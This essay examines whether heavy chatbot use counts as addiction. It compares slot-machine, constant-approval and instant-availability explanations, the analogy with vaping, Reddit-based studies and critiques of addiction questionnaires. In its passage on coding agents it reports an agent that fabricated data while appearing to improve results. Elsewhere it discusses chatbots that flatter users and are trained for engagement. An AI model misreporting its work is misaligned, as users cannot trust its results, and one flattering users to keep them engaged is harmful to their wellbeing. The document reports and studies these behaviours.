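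Nir Eyal, a writer on product design, had already turned variable rewards into advice for companies in *Hooked* (2014). His Hook model has four steps. A trigger, such as a notification or a moment of boredom, prompts an action, such as opening an app. The action brings a variable reward, and the user then makes an investment, such as following an account, that makes the next visit more rewarding. Chatbots easily fit three of these steps, but it is doubtful that they fit the variable reward. Loneliness can be the trigger, typing a sentence is an easy action, and whatever users disclose about themselves is an investment if the chatbot stores it.

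Shen and Yoon (2025) applied similar reasoning to chatbots in *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*, presented at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference. They identified four patterns: replies that differ from one attempt to the next, text that appears word by word, notifications, and empathetic, agreeable replies. They compared the differing replies to a slot machine's uncertain payouts, and the word-by-word display to the machine's graphics, which signal that a reward may be coming. They based their argument about dopamine on earlier neuroscience and did not measure dopamine in chatbot users.

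A chatbot's replies can also vary in wording without varying in reward. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, a philosophical paper, counts only uncertainty about whether a reward will come, or how large it will be, as making an activity more addictive. A user who regenerates "That sounds exhausting" and gets "That must be so draining" receives much the same comfort in different words.

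The claim is also older than chatbots and very broad. *Internet Addiction*, a 2012 review, held that the internet as a whole, including email and texting, works on a variable-ratio schedule. If email shares the schedule, the schedule cannot fully explain why a chatbot would be harder to leave than an inbox.

### Coding agents

The slot machine comparison fits coding agents best. These are programs that write, run and correct software from a written request. In *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, Anthropic's data scientists advise users to "Treat it like a slot machine". They save their work, let the agent run for half an hour, and then either accept the result or start again, because starting over often works better than correcting mistakes. This is sensible advice, not a sign of compulsion. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, the task takes two and a half attempts on average,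 and then it is finished. Playing a slot machine has no such end point, although developers can also keep going by adding more features.

Some developers describe losing control. Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who went without sleep when he first got hooked on Claude and spent two months prompting it excessively, building many tools he never used. In a 2026 survey of 305 developers by the coding-education company Coddy Tech, 43% said they had kept coding after hours although they meant to stop, and 32% had put off sleep (商傳媒, *八成開發者陷AI寫碼依賴困境 生產力迷思恐釀職場倦怠*, 2026). Continuing after deciding to stop is closer to compulsive use than working long hours is. But half of the respondents said their employers expected more output because of AI, and that pressure would keep people working even without any dopamine effect.

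The mixture of success and failure that the view requires does seem to exist in *vibe coding*, which means building software by describing it to an AI, often without reading the code. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' published accounts, classified 64% of the recorded experiences as instant success and flow, 13% as repeated prompting and 11% as breakdown or abandonment. People may be keener to write about successes, which would inflate the 64% figure. Respondents to the survey in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) agreed only moderately that everything occasionally just works, but consistently that having to prompt again is common.

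Thomas's version of the gambling comparison partly undermines it. On a modern slot machine with many lines, a player can stake 20 cents, get 15 back and hear celebratory sounds despite losing 5 cents. She thinks AI-generated code often works like this, because it looks finished and its faults emerge weeks later. Jiralerspong (2026), in *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)*, tells a story close to his own experience, in which a researcher celebrates a 15% improvement before finding that the agent had invented the data, with only five distinct examples among a thousand. In both cases the user feels rewarded nearly every time and learns of the failure much later, so the reward schedule during the session is closer to continuous than to variable.

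An experiment that recorded developers' brain activity also fits the comparison poorly. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) reports that developers had a higher cognitive load when working with a coding agent than with AI that did not act on its own, and that their interest in the outcome weakened when they no longer made the changes themselves. If unpredictable success made the work more compelling, one might expect their interest to grow. The finding is not decisive, because a person can lose interest in a project and still want to send one more prompt.

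Coding agents are faster than older tools as well as less predictable. LeadDev's *The "just one more prompt" era is here* (2026) attributes late-night prompting to both small, frequent rewards and reduced friction. Developers used to get stuck and would often take a break. Accounts of people who now work through the night therefore support the instant-availability explanation about as well as the unpredictable-rewards one.

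### The objection from constant approval

A validating chatbot approves of nearly every message, so its approval is close to continuous reinforcement. By the arithmetic above, this approval should produce tiny prediction errors, and users should leave soon after it stops. On social media, by contrast, users have to wait for other people to approve. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* quotes a former president of Facebook, who recalled that the aim was to give users a "little dopamine hit every once in a while", when somebody liked or commented on a post.

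Ratings from Chai, a companion app, show how steady the reward can be. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) report in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that users gave four stars, the top mark, to 84.3% of the replies they rated, and one star to only 1.6%. The average is about 3.8, so for a user who expects an average reply, a four-star reply is 0.2 stars better than expected and a one-star reply is 2.8 stars worse. These figures are a rough guide, because users who rate replies may be more satisfied than the rest, and the models of early 2023 were far weaker than today's.

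Developers have reasons to make rewards even more frequent. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live product test in which training a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions raised their rate by up to 28%, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Chatbots may also be more predictable than people. Xie and Xie (2025) argue in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* that generative models' output varies less than people's. If unpredictability were the main attraction, an unpredictable friend should be harder to leave than a chatbot.

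Constant approval and unpredictable reward are therefore rival explanations, although writers often list them side by side. Shen and Yoon include both among their four patterns and connect both to dopamine. A product can have both features, but the same reward cannot be both constant and unpredictable. An author who cites both needs to say which reward each claim refers to.

Compulsive use also occurs where the reward is dependable. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) analysed online posts about obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel driven to repeat acts that relieve anxiety, such as asking whether they have done something terrible. One user wrote of ChatGPT, "I can ask it anything and get reassurance. It's so hard to stop." Reassurance probably brings relief, but then the doubt returns and the person asks again. This cycle can happen even when the answer is predictable. However, one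 post reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering requests for reassurance, so reassurance was not always available. The "AI Genie" study of Reddit posts also links dependence to getting exactly what one asks for.

Users who know that praise is automatic can enjoy it anyway, as Mishra and Warr argued. In TechRadar's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, one woman said she got "dopamine hits" from ChatGPT's approval "even as I'm rolling my eyes". She was describing a feeling, not a brain measurement, and she may have liked the approval without wanting it much. Another user, Abbey, had relied on the chatbot's support against a difficult manager until it accidentally took the manager's side, which changed her view of it. Her reaction fits continuous reinforcement, after which a single failure stands out, but she may simply have realised that the chatbot would agree with anyone.

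### When approval is constant but quality varies

Supporters can argue that approval is only part of what a chatbot's reply offers. Every reply may be kind, but few are funny, perceptive or beautifully written, and those few would keep people writing. The distinction in *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds* supports this argument, since a reward that always arrives can still vary in size. *Neural Reward Processing in Digital Addiction* proposes that digital addiction develops where rewards are both frequent and highly variable. Rewards can easily be both if their size varies, but not if they simply come or don't, because a reward that nearly always comes hardly varies. The paper's proposal is conceptual and untested.

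If this argument is right, unpredictability can still explain why people return to chatbots, but approval adds nothing to the explanation. Suppose that approval is worth 3 points in every reply, and that one reply in ten adds 5 points of wit or insight. The user expects 3.5 points on average, so an ordinary reply falls short by 0.5 and an exceptional one exceeds expectations by 4.5. Without the approval, the user expects only 0.5 points, but both differences stay the same. A colder chatbot that was witty or insightful just as often should therefore keep people returning just as much, and limiting flattery would do little to help regulators reduce compulsive use.

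A mixed account is also possible, in which a chatbot agrees every time but the user feels truly understood only now and then. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate how understood each reply made them feel and measuring how much the ratings vary. Messages of romantic interest may be one example of an exceptional moment. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, among people whose chatbot conversations had turned delusional, such a message from either side predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. But the study did not measure whether these messages came as a surprise, and people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to write or prompt them.

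### Experiments on return visits

No published experiment appears to have varied only the unpredictability of chatbot replies and then counted return visits. Two studies on Chai come close, but their results support opposite conclusions.

Irvine and colleagues had a second model score several candidate replies and showed the user only the best. When they trained that model to favour replies after which users kept talking and did not press the regenerate button, 30.3% more users were still active on day 30 than without any filter, and regenerations fell by about 8%. Under a strict slot-machine account, users should have returned less, because filtering out poor replies makes rewards steadier and regenerating a reply is like pulling the lever again. In a related test, a filter trained to avoid one-star replies lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while one trained to find four-star replies lengthened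 them by only 1.2%, which could be due to chance. However, four-star ratings were too common to identify exceptional replies, and the filters also raised average quality, which could explain the returns.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, came closer to adding unpredictability. They assigned thousands of new users to each of several chatbots for 30 days. In one version, the system picked one of three models at random to write each reply. This version held people's attention for longer than any of the three models alone, and longer than the much larger GPT-3.5. That suggests mixing had an effect of its own, since otherwise the blend should have fallen between its best and worst components. The reason could be uncertainty about the next reply, but it could also be variety or the way each model built on the others' contributions. Lu and colleagues prefer the last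 explanation. The figures for persistence are also mixed, because Vicuna, one of the three models, kept far fewer users at first but then lost them more slowly than the blend did. The few who stayed with Vicuna may have been unusually keen, however.

Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), measured whether people returned but did not vary how unpredictable the rewards were. It assigned people to a daily session with either a companion chatbot or word games. After the study, 62% of the word-game group continued with their task, compared with 22% of the chatbot group. Word games arguably offer less predictable rewards, since players may not solve the puzzle, but the two activities differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be much evidence about unpredictability.

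A good test of this view would vary how predictable the replies are while keeping their average quality constant. The researchers would generate several replies to each message and score them from 0 to 10 for interest and usefulness, ignoring how approving they were. The first schedule would use only replies that score 7. The second would use 5s and 9s in random order, which also average 7. The third would alternate the same 5s and 9s, to separate the effect of unpredictability from that of variety. The researchers would try each schedule on two groups, one getting warmly approving replies and the other neutral ones. Each participant would set a daily limit, and the main outcome would be how often they came back after reaching it. With about 3,000 people in each of the six groups, the study could also detect a rise from 20% to 23% in the share still returning on day 30.

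If unpredictability drives compulsive use, people on the random schedule should break their limits more often than people on the other two, whether or not the chatbot approves of them. If approval drives it, people using the approving versions should break their limits more often on every schedule. In a final week, the researchers could give everyone replies that score 5 and see who leaves first. On the conditioning account, people who had always received a 7 should leave first.

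## The view that instant availability makes chatbots hard to resist, and the vaping comparison

Another explanation of compulsive use is that a chatbot answers within seconds at any hour, whereas a friend may be asleep, at work or tired of the subject. On this view, chatbots would be hard to resist even if their replies were neither flattering nor surprising, because people tend to choose what they can have immediately.

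### Delay discounting

*Delay discounting* is the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. In the 1980s the psychologist James Mazur showed that a simple formula predicts how pigeons choose between small, early rewards and larger, later ones. It also fits people's choices about money fairly well:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the reward's value with no wait, D is the length of the wait, k measures the person's impatience, and V is the reward's value at the moment of choosing.

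Suppose someone comes home upset after a quarrel at work. A friend's reply would be worth 10 but will take three hours to arrive, while a chatbot's reply is worth only 6 but comes at once. If k is 0.5 per hour, the friend's reply is worth 10/(1 + 0.5 × 3) = 4 now, so the person chooses the chatbot. A day earlier, the same person would have chosen the friend, because the chatbot's reply, then 24 hours away, would have been worth 6/13, or 0.46, and the friend's, 27 hours away, 10/14.5, or 0.69.

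| When the person chooses | Value of friend's reply | Value of chatbot's reply | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours before | 0.69 | 0.46 | Friend |
| 6 hours before | 1.82 | 1.50 | Friend |
| 2.5 hours before | 2.67 | 2.67 | Either |
| 1 hour before | 3.33 | 4.00 | Chatbot |
| At the time | 4.00 | 6.00 | Chatbot |

The preference reverses because three extra hours matter little when both replies are a day away and a great deal when one of them is immediate. If people discounted a reply by a fixed percentage for every hour of waiting, the three-hour gap would reduce the value of the friend's reply by the same proportion however far off both replies were, and the preference would never reverse. Impatience therefore makes people break their own plans only if it is steepest over the shortest waits.

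Someone can sincerely resolve on Monday to phone a friend on Tuesday evening, and just as sincerely prefer the chatbot when the time comes. This change in preference is a part of compulsive use that evidence about liking leaves out.

The formula also shows how speed and approval could work together. In the example, the friend would win by answering within 80 minutes, and the chatbot would lose if it took more than an hour. If extra warmth raised the value of the chatbot's reply from 6 to 8, it could take up to two hours and still win. But a reply worth less than 4 would lose however fast it came, so availability alone is not enough. A phone also offers music, films and games just as quickly, so supporters of this view still have to explain why some people cannot stop using a chatbot in particular.

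The value of k in the example is made up. Most estimates of k come from choices about money. People with addictions tend to discount more steeply than others, but this could be a cause of the addiction or a result of it. The example also treats the two replies as alternatives. Mazur's pigeons gave up one reward by choosing the other, but a person can talk to a chatbot at seven and still read the friend's message at ten. Discounting explains why the chatbot comes first, but it explains neglected friendships only if people who already feel better stop writing to their friends. It applies more directly to sleep, because an hour of chat at midnight takes away an hour of rest, which would have brought its benefit the next morning.

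### The "AI Genie" study

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from users' own accounts. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, written between ChatGPT's release and the end of April 2025. They used a language model to find the posts closest in meaning to phrases such as "addiction", screened them by hand, and added up to three of the most popular comments on each. Of the resulting 794 entries, 334 were relevant, mostly people describing their own addictive use.

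The paper uses *AI Genie* to mean the experience of getting exactly what one wants with minimal effort. This has three parts. Topics, characters and conversations are practically unlimited, users can shape the replies to their taste, and they only have to type a request. Only the last part concerns availability. A friend who answered every message within seconds would be as available as a chatbot but could not offer the same range of characters. The university's summary, UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, describes chatbots as granting requests "instantly and with little effort", which emphasizes speed more than the paper does.

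Shen and colleagues sorted the cases into three types:

- *Escapist role-play* (125 entries) means immersion in fictional worlds, sometimes with many characters. One user became attached to a television character and came to spend all their time on stories about him. In 22 entries the writer already had a problem with maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life.
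- *Pseudosocial companion* (86 entries) means attachment to a chatbot as if it were a partner, friend or relative. Loneliness came up in 23 entries. One writer had gone years without kind company, and cried at the chatbot's replies.
- *Epistemic rabbit hole* (13 entries) means asking question after question, at the expense of work or health, while feeling productive.

The remaining 110 entries have no assigned type. Sexual content appeared in 23 entries, but the researchers did not make it a fourth type because they saw it as one use of chatbots rather than a distinct way of relating to them.

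Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The percentages below are shares of those 197, not of the whole sample.

| Symptom | All 197 entries | Escapist role-play (83) | Pseudosocial companion (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 55% | 66% | 47% |
| Conflict | 32% | 34% | 33% |
| Trouble managing emotions | 24% | 17% | 36% |
| Relapse | 23% | 23% | 22% |
| Withdrawal | 19% | 17% | 22% |
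| Mood modification | 14% | 13% | 19% |
| Cognitive change, such as brain fog | 12% | 12% | 10% |

Six entries also described personality change, and two described dreams about relapsing. Few users needed more and more time for the same effect, so tolerance does not appear.

Salience is the most common symptom, but it is a weak sign of addiction, as critics of these checklists argue. Relapse is closer to compulsive use, and it appeared in 45 of the 334 entries (13%). One of these writers reported downloading the app again every time they deleted it, and feeling physical pain in their chest when they did anything else.

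The study offers little direct support for speed as the cause. Of the design features the researchers linked to each type, instant feedback appeared in only two rabbit-hole entries, while agreeableness appeared in 13 companion entries and customisation in 22 role-play entries. But this is weak evidence against the availability view, because people rarely comment on something every chatbot does and are more likely to notice flattery than a quick reply.

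The accounts of recovery are more informative. In 79 entries, people rated something they had tried. The most common approach was to cut down or stop, often by deleting the app or account, which helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Delay discounting would predict modest results, because reinstalling an app takes a minute or two, and a delay that short barely reduces the value of a reply. Role-players rated hobbies and similar outlets, such as drawing, gaming or writing stories by hand, as helpful in 18 of 19 entries. These activities also offer an immediate reward, but without constant praise, so their success fits the availability explanation better than the approval one, at least for role-players.

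All four companion users who rated spending more time with people said it helped, while none of the three role-players did. A split this complete would occur by chance only about once in 35 tries, but the researchers compared several strategies across several types of user, so one such result is not surprising. If the difference is real, it suggests that companion users were missing affection, which availability alone does not supply.

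### What the Reddit accounts cannot show

The accounts show that some people have these experiences, but not how many, because the researchers searched for people who already used words like "addiction". UBC News quotes the senior author, Dongwook Yoon, calling AI addiction "a growing problem causing many harms". The accounts describe harm, but the study did not measure whether the problem is growing.

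The posts also match Griffiths's six components partly because the team used his framework to judge which search results were relevant and to name the symptoms. A post that fitted the framework was therefore more likely to enter the sample and to count as evidence for it. A clinician who interviewed the same people might find that some did not meet the criteria for any disorder, or that depression came first and explained their other symptoms.

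The study also had no comparison group. Millions of people use chatbots that are just as fast and customisable, and stop without difficulty. To find out whether the genie-like qualities make stopping hard, researchers would have to show that people who struggle to stop encounter more of them, or vary those qualities in an experiment. The recovery figures may also leave out people who quit easily and never posted, and people who quit for good and left the forum.

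*Frictionless Love* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that speed alone explains compulsive use. It reports that users of companion chatbots show different signs of behavioural addiction depending on the role the chatbot plays, and it names romantic companions as a likely case for stricter rules. Speed cannot explain this difference, because a chatbot tutor and a chatbot lover answer equally fast. The difference might come from the kind of person who chooses each role.

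### Who compares chatbots with tobacco

Commentators who worry about constant access often compare AI to tobacco. The Washington Examiner's *AI needs a warning label before it's too late* calls AI "a mind-altering tool already in children's pockets" and recalls that cigarette makers denied the risks until lawsuits forced them to print warnings. OSnews makes the same comparison in the headline *Will AI chatbots be the tobacco of the future?* A mock health warning on the personal blog thequantumspiritualist (2025) lists "dependency on 24/7 emotional validation" among the effects of daily use.

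Others prefer a broader comparison with drugs. Psychiatric Times (2025) points out that many people take drugs for pleasure or performance without becoming addicted, while others fall into compulsive use, and finds the same of chatbots, "especially in the young". This comparison allows for the large majority who have no trouble. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues that governments should keep companion chatbots away from minors with the legal tools they already use against harmful drugs and medical devices. It describes bots as "always available and non-judgmental" and warns that teenagers may choose them over messier human relationships. *From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) argues that the proposed bans for children are really product recalls, and that companies need a shared minimum safety standard because any firm that acts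 alone will lose users to competitors.

Vaping is a closer comparison to chatbot use than smoking is. A cigarette burns down in about five minutes, and smokers usually have to go outside. A vape has no such end point and leaves little smell, so people can use it in bed or in a school toilet, a few puffs at a time. But the comparison holds only to the extent that chatbots share the features that make vaping addictive, and the most important of those is how fast nicotine reaches the brain.

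### Why fast nicotine is more addictive

Inhaled nicotine reaches the brain in roughly 10 to 20 seconds, while nicotine from a skin patch enters the blood over hours. The figures below for cigarettes and patches come from a 2009 review by Neal Benowitz and colleagues. The e-cigarette figures come from tests that Peter Hajek's group in London ran on the high-strength American version of Juul.

| Product | Time to peak level in the blood | Typical peak (nanograms per millilitre) |
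|---|---|---|
| Cigarette | 5–8 minutes | 15–30 |
| High-strength e-cigarette | about 5 minutes | about 20 |
| 21 mg patch | 2–12 hours, depending on the brand | 12–23 |

Patches and cigarettes produce similar peak nicotine levels, but dependence on patches is rare. Part of the reason is that a rapid rise in nicotine produces a sharper burst of dopamine. Smokers also learn to connect puffing with reward, because a small reward follows each puff within seconds. At ten puffs a cigarette, someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day gets 200 of these rewards daily. A person who puts on a patch in the morning feels no immediate reward, so they don't learn that connection. A steady level of nicotine also leaves the brain's receptors less responsive. Patch users are mostly people trying to quit, so they aren't a typical group, but other drugs show the same pattern. Nora Volkow's brain-imaging studies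 found that the stimulant methylphenidate produces a high when injected but seldom when swallowed, even at doses with similar effects on the brain's dopamine system.

E-cigarettes vary more than cigarettes do, and weaker devices deliver nicotine more slowly. Domb (2025) writes in *Vape to save your pet* that one vape contains 40 milligrams of nicotine, equivalent to one or two packs of cigarettes, without the tar or carbon monoxide.

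Dependence among young vapers appears to be getting worse. Researchers at the University of Southern California, writing in JAMA Network Open in late 2025, analysed a large annual survey of American school pupils. Among those who had vaped nicotine in the past month, the share who did so daily rose from 15% in 2020 to 29% in 2024. Among the daily vapers, the share who had tried to quit and failed rose from 28% to 53%. Fewer pupils vaped at all by 2024, so part of the increase may have come from casual users quitting while more dependent users continued. Still, failed attempts to quit are a direct measure of compulsive use, and no survey of chatbot users on this scale includes such a measure.

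Nicotine's speed matters because of its effect on learning, which is separate from delay discounting, although writers on chatbots tend to treat the two as one argument. With a discount rate k of 0.5 per hour, a five-minute wait lowers the value of a chatbot's reply only from 6 to 5.76, too little to change anyone's choice. Short delays affect learning much more, because a reward that comes minutes after an action is harder to connect with it. Researchers could therefore test the two accounts by making a chatbot pause for five minutes before each reply. If compulsive users then gradually used it less, chatbots would resemble nicotine in how their speed affects learning. If they cut back only when the wait reached an hour or more, delay discounting would be the better explanation, and the chatbot's advantage would come from how slowly people reply.

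### What carries over from vaping

The vaping comparison fits well on constant, discreet access. One of the Reddit users in the "AI Genie" study reinstalled a chatbot app in a doctor's waiting room, spent 25 minutes there in sexual role-play, then felt guilty and deleted it. The user could have done this without anyone nearby noticing, and delay discounting would predict the quick change of mind afterwards.

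Like vapes, chatbots have no natural end, though the similarity is only partial. A film ends and a friend has to go to bed, but a chatbot always replies to the last message. Shen and colleagues argue that removing such stopping cues keeps people engaged longer than they intended. However, *Supportive?*, which covers the MIT Media Lab's survey of regular companion users, found that more than 90% reported sessions of less than an hour. It also found that 42% logged on only a few times a week, whereas regular cigarette smokers seldom skip most days of the week, though people are poor at estimating their own screen time.

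Young people have taken up both vaping and chatbots quickly. *Co-designing AI with young people to create tailored vaping awareness messages* (Sun, 2025) reports that vaping among Australians aged 15 to 24 rose from 4.5% in 2019 to about 17.9% in 2022–23. Brain & Life's *How AI impacts youth mental health* cites a Pew finding that almost two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, and that 30% of all American teenagers do so daily. The article also reports that nearly one in five teenagers and young adults turn to chatbots when stressed, angry or sad, up from one in eight a year earlier. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), some teenagers describe use that became hard to control. But rapid uptake is poor evidence of addictiveness, since many teenagers use chatbots for homework, whereas they vape mostly for the nicotine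 or the company.

Vape makers have begun to borrow from apps. UW-CTRI's *Smart vapes*, from a tobacco research centre at the University of Wisconsin, describes devices with games, touchscreens, and points and rankings that reward vaping more. Domb writes about a vape with a virtual pet that stays alive only if the user keeps puffing. Its two inventors first planned a device on which vaping would kill the pet. These products suggest that manufacturers expect attachment and games to add to nicotine's appeal, but they don't show that either would be enough without nicotine.

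### What does not carry over

Nicotine binds to receptors on nerve cells, and with regular use the brain grows more of them. When a smoker stops, those receptors go without nicotine, and irritability, hunger and poor concentration usually follow within a day. This physical dependence occurs whatever the smoker thinks about cigarettes, whereas a chatbot's reply affects the brain only through how the reader interprets it. People may be miserable when they lose a chatbot, but not because a drug has left their body.

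Nicotine also has a measurable dose, which a chatbot lacks. Chatbot use could be measured in minutes, messages or compliments, with different results. A user who exchanges four long, tender messages before bed could be more attached than one who sends two hundred questions about a spreadsheet.

Because nicotine is a single ingredient, researchers can remove it. In 2015 Eric Donny and colleagues published a trial in which 840 smokers received free cigarettes for six weeks without knowing how much nicotine they contained. By the end, those given normal cigarettes smoked about 21 a day, and those given the least nicotine smoked about 15. Nicotine clearly mattered, but people still smoked a good deal during the six weeks with most of it removed. Habit, taste and the feel of a cigarette evidently matter too, so compulsive behaviour may be possible without much of a drug.

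The same experiment with a chatbot would remove one quality at a time, such as approval, speed or customisation, and measure how much people still used it. Until someone runs this experiment, nobody can say which quality, if any, drives chatbot use the way nicotine drives vaping. For the same reason, chatbots have no obvious equivalent of the nicotine patch, which supplies the addictive ingredient more slowly.

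### What chatbot use replaces

Warnings about vaping usually leave out its benefit to adult smokers, who avoid most of the toxic products of burning tobacco by switching to e-cigarettes. In a 2019 trial of 886 British smokers by Hajek and colleagues, 18% of those given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking a year later, compared with 9.9% of those given patches, gum or similar products. Among those who had stopped, 80% of the e-cigarette group were still vaping, while 9% of the other group were still using their patches or gum. Many had swapped one dependence for a less harmful one. A teenager who has never smoked has no worse habit to replace, so becoming dependent on vaping only does harm.

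Digital Tattoo's *AI Companions*, an educational page from the University of British Columbia, compares the health risks of social isolation with those of smoking, and says chatbots could help people stay healthy by making them feel less lonely. Psychiatric Times (2026) likens loneliness to smoking 15 cigarettes a day and suggests companions could help older people manage their medicines and let people with social anxiety practise conversation. It also warns that some users call their companions addictive and irreplaceable.

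The cigarette figure comes from studies that compared death rates among people with weaker and stronger social ties, and much of the risk may come from having nobody to notice a fall or insist on a visit to the doctor. A chatbot can make people feel less lonely while still leaving them without anyone to do these things. It could even prolong their isolation if feeling better leads them to stop looking for company.

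Tappin explains in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the question has no general answer, because the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise. An hour with a companion app may be an improvement for a housebound widower who would have spent it alone watching television, but it is a loss for a student who would have slept, even if the two conversations are identical.

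Surveys give only a rough idea of which case is more common. Dazed reports on a study by the children's media group Common Sense, in which 6% of teenagers spent more time with AI companions than with friends and a large majority preferred talking to people. Few teenagers therefore appear to have replaced their friends with chatbots, and some of the 6% could have had hardly any friends to begin with. The figures also leave out time that chatbots take from sleep or schoolwork rather than from friends.

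## The view that heavy chatbot use is mostly not addiction

Sceptics attribute most heavy chatbot use to enthusiasm, work or a problem the person had before using chatbots. They argue that studies reporting high rates of addiction often count these users as addicted, along with people who cannot stop.

### A review of twelve studies

The psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo led a review published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the 12 original studies they examined do not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Impram complains that researchers use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences, so the team checked what each study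 had measured before accepting its label. In one of the 12, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot, but neither figure measures whether the students could have given it up.

The review has serious limits. The records of its original database search no longer exist, so nobody can repeat the search or see what it missed. The team later verified each source against published records, dropped a doctoral dissertation and a healthcare survey, and added an overlooked study that combined app reviews with a survey of 66 users. The final set of 12 studies is not exhaustive, and two are preprints. The review also covers robots and older scripted chatbots, so only some of its evidence concerns the chatbots people use today.

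A small survey could also miss chatbot addiction if it is rare. If one user in 200 were addicted, a random survey of 66 users would have a 72% chance of including no one who was addicted (0.995⁶⁶ ≈ 0.72). The review is therefore a good reason to doubt claims that chatbot addiction is established, but it gives little reason to think the condition doesn't exist.

### The four functions of an attachment bond

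Attachment theory grew out of the psychiatrist John Bowlby's work on young children. A person with a stable attachment wants to stay close to someone, turns to them as a safe haven when distressed, uses them as a secure base from which to explore, and suffers when they are apart. A toddler in a park, for example, may keep his father in sight, run back to him after a fall, head for the slide once he feels better, and cry if his father walks off.

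Liking someone and seeing them often are not enough to make a person turn to them for support. Someone may enjoy chatting with the same barista every morning for years and never think of calling her after a bad diagnosis.

Chatbots come closest to meeting the safe-haven condition, since many people do take their troubles to them. There is also evidence of distress at separation. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a study of Replika users who grieved when updates or technical faults disrupted their companion. But people also get upset when they lose a service they rely on. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress after the sudden loss of a digital support service may be an expected response, and a consumer protection issue. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 scoping review, cites research in which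 users felt "incompleteness" without AI, which some researchers interpret as a sign of a deep emotional bond. But a translator who has organised her working day around a chatbot could feel much the same for practical reasons, without any affection for it.

The secure base is the hardest function to demonstrate. Researchers would have to show that having the chatbot makes people bolder elsewhere, for instance that a shy user goes to a party because he can talk it over with the chatbot afterwards. Existing questionnaires do not necessarily measure this. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. The scale measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration for the AI. A user could score highly on all three without becoming any bolder.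 Neuroscience News reports a similar caution about another such scale, that its results do not mean people are forming genuine attachments to AI. The problem is older than chatbots. *Exploring Emotional Connections*, by Mitchell and Jeon, found that research on bonds with robots rarely drew on established attachment theory.

The four attachment functions are a demanding standard that many good friendships would fail. They also have little bearing on addiction. A gambler can be addicted to a slot machine without seeking comfort from it after a bereavement, and children are attached to their parents without being addicted to them. A chatbot that served as a secure base would encourage its user to go out more. Even if sceptics are right that chatbot users are not truly attached, it does not follow that few of them are addicted.

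### Questionnaires that count enthusiasm

The sceptics' strongest evidence concerns measurement. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling chatbot use an addiction requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and that the research had not provided it. They fear that the label will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool. Researchers have since produced more scales, and Diel and colleagues found that many measures of AI dependence were adapted from scales for social media, smartphones or the internet.

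The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, the most popular measure of problematic social media use, has one question for each of Griffiths's six components. The table paraphrases each question and gives a hypothetical reason why a chatbot user with no addiction might say yes.

| Component | What the scale asks about | A harmless reason to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Spending a lot of time thinking about it or planning to use it | A novelist is planning tomorrow's scene |
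| Tolerance | Feeling an urge to use it more and more | A new user keeps discovering what it can do |
| Mood modification | Using it to forget personal problems | Someone wants half an hour's rest from a divorce |
| Withdrawal | Becoming restless or troubled when barred from it | An employer blocks it the day before a deadline |
| Relapse | Trying to cut down without success | A student means to write unaided, but coursework piles up |
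| Conflict | Using it so much that work or study suffers | None that is obvious |

The tolerance question covers the urge to use a chatbot more, but doesn't cover whether the effect has weakened. A person may feel that urge simply because they are enjoying the chatbot more.

Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, tested whether the six components reflect a single underlying addiction. They gave the Bergen scale and a similar one to 2,761 pupils in Valencia and Madrid, with an average age of nearly 15, and also measured their mental health. On both scales, a model with two groups of symptoms fitted the answers better than a model with one. Pupils who scored higher on the first group (mood modification, relapse, withdrawal and conflict) were more depressed, anxious and lonely, and less satisfied with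 their lives. The second group, salience and tolerance, had the opposite associations. A total score therefore combines symptoms linked to worse mental health with symptoms that, in this sample, were linked to better wellbeing.

The result does not show that thinking about Instagram all day is good for teenagers. Models of this kind usually estimate both associations together, and if this one did, the result compares pupils with similar levels of the more serious symptoms. The survey also took place at one point in time and concerned social media rather than chatbots. Still, chatbot scales that use the same components probably have the same fault, and it is up to the people who publish addiction rates to show otherwise.

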